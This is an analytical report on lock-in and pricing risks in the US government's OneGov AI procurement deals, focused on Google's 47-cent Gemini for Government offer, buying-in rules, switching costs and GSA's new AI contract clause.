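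Lock-in can leave a customer better off. Jeon and Menicucci (2023) modelled two firms competing for customers who will later face a switching cost. The firms can't charge less than zero, so they attract customers with free extras. Google's offer looks similar: the price is close to zero, and it includes free training and additional users. In such a market, firms give customers some of their expected later profit up front. For the agency in the example, a free year that would otherwise cost $1.8 million makes up for three years of overpaying by $600,000 a year, but only if the agency would have bought the product at full price anyway.

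Jeon and Menicucci also found that data portability, the ability to take one's data to another supplier, strengthens competition after customers are locked in but can weaken the initial competition to attract them. Stronger exit rights for agencies might therefore lead to fewer offers as low as 47 cents.

### Buying-in

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 3.5* (2026) defines "buying-in" as submitting an offer below anticipated costs while expecting to make up the loss after award. The supplier might expect to do this by increasing the contract amount, for example through overpriced changes, or by winning follow-on contracts at "artificially high prices".

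The rule doesn't ban buying-in, but it tells contracting officers to stop suppliers from recovering their losses through contract changes or follow-on contracts "subject to cost analysis" (an examination of the supplier's own costs). It also advises the government to get a price commitment covering as much of the programme as practical, through a multiyear contract or options with agreed prices.

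Google's offer almost certainly meets the first half of the definition, since 47 cents can't cover a year of service for even a small agency. The second half depends on what Google expects, which no public evidence settles. Even if Google planned to recover its losses, the rule might not stop it. Agencies usually compare the prices of commercial products with market prices rather than analyzing the supplier's costs, so the restriction on follow-on contracts probably wouldn't affect a Gemini renewal. It's also unclear whether the restriction covers separate purchases, such as the paid cloud services an agency may use with Gemini.

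The advice about price commitments is more useful. If an agency's 47-cent order had included an option to renew at, say, $15 per user for two years, the agency would have known the later price before its staff started using the product. It might have needed three quotes for an order that large, but getting them would also have made it compare products.

Jessica Tillipman, associate dean for government procurement law studies at George Washington University, applied the buying-in rule to OneGov in a March 2026 paper. She described the promotional price as "a nominal cost that makes the transaction sound exciting and low risk", according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), with the true burdens coming later, including the later price, operational dependence and weaker bargaining power. She warned that the leverage agencies had during the promotion would "not survive renewal".

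Tillipman's main remedy is a binding price for the period after the promotion, agreed before an agency adopts the product. She also proposes limits on pilot projects, so that a trial doesn't become a department-wide system by default, and wants agencies to track how dependent they are becoming. She would require suppliers to publish their later prices and terms as a condition of taking part in OneGov.

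The renewals since March are evidence against the bleakest reading of her warning. OpenAI and Anthropic both replaced their $1 offers with discounts off their list prices. Neither new price looks artificially high, so GSA evidently had some leverage left. But heavy users may still face large bills, and Google, the supplier with the most at stake at the Defense Department, has not announced its follow-on price.

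### Habits, files and agents

Tillipman distinguishes technical lock-in, where an agency's files or software won't work with another supplier's product, from behavioural lock-in, where people stay because switching is a nuisance. She thinks the OneGov deals may not create much technical lock-in to a single product, but behavioural lock-in has already begun. At a webinar in August 2026, she said she "would weep" if she had to destroy her Claude account and the projects in it, FedScoop reported.

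The figures from GenAI.mil support her only for the minority of users who use the portal nearly every day and could have habits that are hard to break. Staff who sent two or three prompts a week in its first months would probably lose little by switching to another tool.

Agencies may find it harder to stop offering AI altogether. FedScoop cited a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organization had not approved. If an agency dropped Gemini without a replacement, more staff might turn to such tools, putting government data at risk. The figure also suggests that many employees are willing to use products other than the one their employer provides.

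Michael Garland, a government procurement lawyer whose clients include IT companies and the federal government, takes technical lock-in more seriously. In a 2026 commentary, he argued that an agency can move raw text and documents easily enough, but not the things it builds from them, such as models fine-tuned on its own data, the indexes behind its search tools, and custom agents. He compared these to a bucket of car parts that the agency owns but that fit only one chassis.

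His examples don't apply equally to the 47-cent package:

- **Fine-tuned models:** agencies adapt models on Google's separate developer platform, so an agency that uses only the main application is unlikely to have any.
- **Search indexes:** a new supplier can build an index from the original documents. This takes time and money, but an agency that left its files in their original systems has not lost anything.
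- **Agents:** employees describe their agents in plain language, so they can copy the description into a rival's agent builder. They would still have to reconnect the data sources and test the result.

Defense Department staff made so many agents in a few weeks that rebuilding one is probably quick, and many are not worth moving. The exceptions are agents that an office has refined over months and now relies on. The department has not said how many such agents it has.

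The ready-made skills in the new Gemini for Government Services could create a stronger technical tie to Google, because an agency that depends on skills written by Google may have no instructions of its own to take elsewhere.

The military has so far committed more to the GenAI.mil portal than to Gemini. The Air Force formally adopted GenAI.mil as its main generative AI platform in January 2026, and the Navy later did the same for certain sensitive unclassified work, according to ExecutiveGov. Adopting the portal then meant adopting Gemini, but it now also offers ChatGPT and Grok, so users can change supplier without leaving it.

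Garland also predicts "emotional incumbency", in which employees become attached to an AI tool that flatters them. The published usage figures can't show whether he is right.

### Two comparisons with Microsoft

A few years before OneGov, Microsoft offered government customers a free security upgrade, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services. The Biden administration had asked large technology companies for help after cyberattacks linked to Russia, China and Iran in the early 2020s.

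The news organization ProPublica found that the upgrade effectively locked agencies in. Once they had installed it, switching to a competitor after the free trial would have been cumbersome and costly, so they had little choice but to pay higher subscription fees. A former Microsoft salesperson said the plan was "successful beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft told ProPublica that its "sole goal" was to support an urgent government request to protect agencies under attack.

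ProPublica drew the parallel with the OneGov prices, including Google's 47 cents. In both cases a supplier gave agencies a product for almost nothing and expected them to pay later. The main difference is that security software is harder to drop, because an agency that removes it has to replace it at once or leave its systems exposed. An agency can run Gemini and ChatGPT side by side for months, and most offices could manage without either for a week.

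The comparison is closer on security reviews. ProPublica reported that agencies often lack the staff to examine cloud products thoroughly, and that FedRAMP says it operates with "an absolute minimum of support staff". GSA defended FedRAMP's oversight. An agency that struggled to review one AI product has good reason to avoid reviewing another, even a cheaper one.

Garland drew a comparison with a Microsoft contract that the Department of Veterans Affairs signed in April 2025. It is worth $4.65 billion, or $930 million a year, which he called what a $1 deal "might turn into after 30 years". He said that Microsoft rarely faces real competition in government and that agencies almost always renew.

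This illustrates where lock-in can lead better than it predicts what will happen with Gemini. The department has more than 400,000 employees and pays Microsoft roughly $2,000 per employee each year, about eight times the price of Google's larger Workspace bundle for agencies. The contract presumably covers much more than a chatbot and document search. Microsoft also built its position over decades when rival office programs could not reliably open complex files made with its software.

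Garland thinks that history could repeat itself faster with AI, because suppliers have no standard way to exchange agents or fine-tuned models and little commercial reason to create one. He contrasts this with email, which got an open standard in 1982, before any supplier was big enough to prevent it. He is right about the missing standard, but plain-language instructions are easier to move than a spreadsheet full of macros.

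He also cited an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that AI companies will need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to pay for the computing infrastructure they are building. He calculated that if agencies paid a proportional share, the government's roughly $20 billion a year in commercial software spending would double. Needing that revenue would give suppliers a reason to want higher prices, but their ability to charge them depends on competition. The estimate also covers the whole industry rather than Google specifically.

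### Rivals on the same price list

GSA responds to concerns about competition by saying that OneGov widens choice. In a statement about an earlier deal, GSA's Laura Stanton invited more AI companies to join "as we continue to expand choice, increase competition, and deliver value", according to FedScoop. GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update* (2025) listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Perplexity among its suppliers and said more agreements were coming.

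GSA has negotiated with all of Google's main rivals, and agencies have been able to buy several competing products for about a dollar each. This is good evidence against the claim that OneGov favours Google. It is less relevant to an agency that installed only one of the products, because the other offers are useful to that agency only if it can afford to switch.

Using two suppliers from the start is probably the strongest protection. OpenAI's and Anthropic's current deals have no minimum commitment, so an agency can keep ChatGPT or Claude available alongside Gemini and pay only for what its staff use. It would still have to review and set up the second product, but it would do so before the renewal, when it isn't under pressure, and the 47-cent price leaves it money for the work.

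Some officials complain that OneGov leaves out agencies' particular needs. Mike Horton, who was recently the Transportation Department's acting chief AI officer, wanted contracts tied to what each agency needs a contractor to do, according to FedScoop. Current and former officials were also confused about which agency is responsible for holding suppliers to their contracts. That could matter when an agency leaves the deal, because if Google or Carahsoft were slow to return its data, the agency would need to know whether to press the company directly or go to GSA.

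Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected later prices to be based on evidence, with suppliers looking at how much agencies had used the products and showing them what the products cost to run. "I don't think it's going to be $1," he said, but he thought the price would be "transparent at least".

The later OpenAI and Anthropic deals partly support his view, since agencies now pay according to use. However, the companies set discounts in their announcements without explaining what the service costs to run. Usage data can also help the supplier. If Google can see that an office runs the same 20 agents every morning, it knows that the office would find it hard to leave.

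Anil Chaudhry, a senior AI adviser at the Transportation Department, defended experimentation more generally. He said at an August forum that employees should take an educated risk "that we can walk back", FedScoop reported. The lock-in argument is about whether agencies can back out of the Google deal, and they had a partial test of that in 2026.

### When agencies had to stop using Claude

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic and the Defense Department had disagreed over the limits of acceptable use, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*.

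The legal analysis site Lawfare reported that OpenAI announced a replacement agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the designation, after only a few days of negotiation, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted it was "rushed". Replacing the tool seems to have taken longer in some places, since the military reportedly kept using Claude afterward.

The Department of Health and Human Services had an easier time when it removed Claude because its staff already had Gemini and ChatGPT. This supports the case for keeping more than one supplier, though the department has not said how much work its staff had to redo.

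The episode shows that agencies can leave an AI supplier when ordered to. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a higher price, because under the ban they could not choose to stay. Claude had also been on OneGov for only about six months, whereas some agencies have had Gemini for more than a year.

The administration was reconsidering the ban on Anthropic by April, and GSA has since agreed a longer deal with the company. An agency that leaves a supplier can evidently come back, which makes leaving less risky. There is no public count of the agencies that went back to Claude, or of those that had become comfortable with Gemini and stayed there.

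### Protections for buyers

The White House budget office's 2025 memorandum M-25-22 tells agencies how to buy AI and includes provisions against vendor lock-in. These provisions bind a supplier such as Google only if GSA or an agency writes them into a contract.

GSA has since written an AI contract clause that builds on the memorandum, according to Mondaq's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause For Schedule Contracts* (2026). GSA published a first draft in March 2026 and gave suppliers two weeks to comment. In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, Tillipman (2026) agreed that the draft dealt with real problems, including weak exit rights and dependence on suppliers, but thought GSA had overloaded it with rules on where AI comes from and what political content it may produce.

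GSA narrowed the clause in June and issued the final version on September 28. It took effect on October 19 as a class deviation from GSA's regulation, and GSA plans a formal rulemaking later. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause applies when an agency buys a product in which a large language model is a "material feature" and government data goes into or comes out of that model. The clause would clearly cover Gemini for Government.

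Several of its terms would help an agency that wanted to leave:

- The government owns its data and any custom developments made specifically for it, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.
- The supplier must keep government data separate from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ends, unless the contracting officer says otherwise.
- The clause also covers data portability and exit planning, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

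These terms help more with files than with AI agents and staff habits. Garland objected to an earlier draft because owning something doesn't make it work on another platform, and that objection still applies. The final clause also excludes metadata and logs from its definition of "data outputs", as Mondaq noted, so an agency may not automatically own the usage records it would want in a price negotiation. The clause does require suppliers to provide an audit trail of certain steps the AI takes, which might supply some of that information.

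GSA also capped what a supplier may owe for the cost of shutting down a system when the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failures. The cap is 25% of the order, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. On a 47-cent order, that would be about 12 cents, so an agency would have to pay almost all of the shutdown costs itself, even if it had a good claim against the supplier.

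It is unclear whether the clause covers the Gemini offer. It applies to new GSA solicitations and the resulting contracts, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. For schedule contracts like Carahsoft's, GSA said it would add the clause through periodic updates and mass modifications. GSA could have added it with the November extension, which came four weeks after the clause took effect, but FedScoop's report mentions no new terms. Before ordering, an agency can ask Carahsoft whether the contract includes the clause.

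The clause, as reported, doesn't require a supplier to state what it will charge after a promotion ends. An agency would have to negotiate that requirement separately, and it would do more than any other protection to address the concern about lock-in.

### How short extensions affect bargaining

Each extension gives agencies more time with a product that costs them almost nothing. At $15 per user per month, the 151 days added by the two extensions would cost the 10,000-person agency in the example about $745,000. Staff may become more attached to Gemini in that time. If that raises the cost of switching by less than $745,000, the agency still comes out ahead, even if Google later charges it the full increase. This assumes that the extensions gave the agency more time at the 47-cent price. If February 28 is only a deadline for new orders, early buyers got no such benefit.

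Agencies have also gained better alternatives. When Google's offer was first due to end, OpenAI had only just agreed to its new terms and Anthropic had not yet agreed to its own. GSA can now compare any price Google proposes with two published discounts lasting at least two years. Google also has a lot to lose, since the Defense Department is the government's biggest technology buyer and its requirements can spread to other customers, as Axios' *AI+ Government* noted when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic.

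The drawback is the lack of notice. One extension came a day before the deadline, and the second came two days after it. If Google announces its price equally late in February, an agency that needs three months to review and set up another product will have to pay for Gemini in the meantime or go without. The agency also can't budget for Gemini until it knows the price.

The extensions have probably saved agencies money while slightly weakening the position of those that just wait. An agency that uses the time to set up a second supplier and record its own usage would be in a stronger position than in September. One longer extension with a stated renewal price would have been better for all agencies.

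### Google's reasons for the price

Google has recently said publicly what it hopes the government will do with Gemini, but not why it charges 47 cents. At the company's October 2026 event, Karen Dahut said Google was "supporting the administration's vision for digital modernization", FedScoop reported. Speaking earlier about the Workspace discount, she had said Google wanted to reach more federal customers. When FedScoop asked in August about the renewal of the Gemini offer, Google replied only with links to examples of how agencies use Gemini. It declined to comment on either extension.

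Ahmad Shadid, an outside commentator, argued in *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* that AI companies are charging nominal prices to gain a foothold and expect much more lucrative contracts later. He compared this to how Palantir, a data analysis company, and SpaceX, a rocket maker, built their government business from low-cost pilot projects.

That is a plausible account of Google's motive, and Google sells agencies other products, including cloud services whose use may grow along with Gemini's. Google also had a more immediate reason to charge so little. OpenAI and Anthropic were already offering their products for $1 when GSA announced the Google deal, and few agencies would have paid Google $20 per user per month to find out whether Gemini was better.
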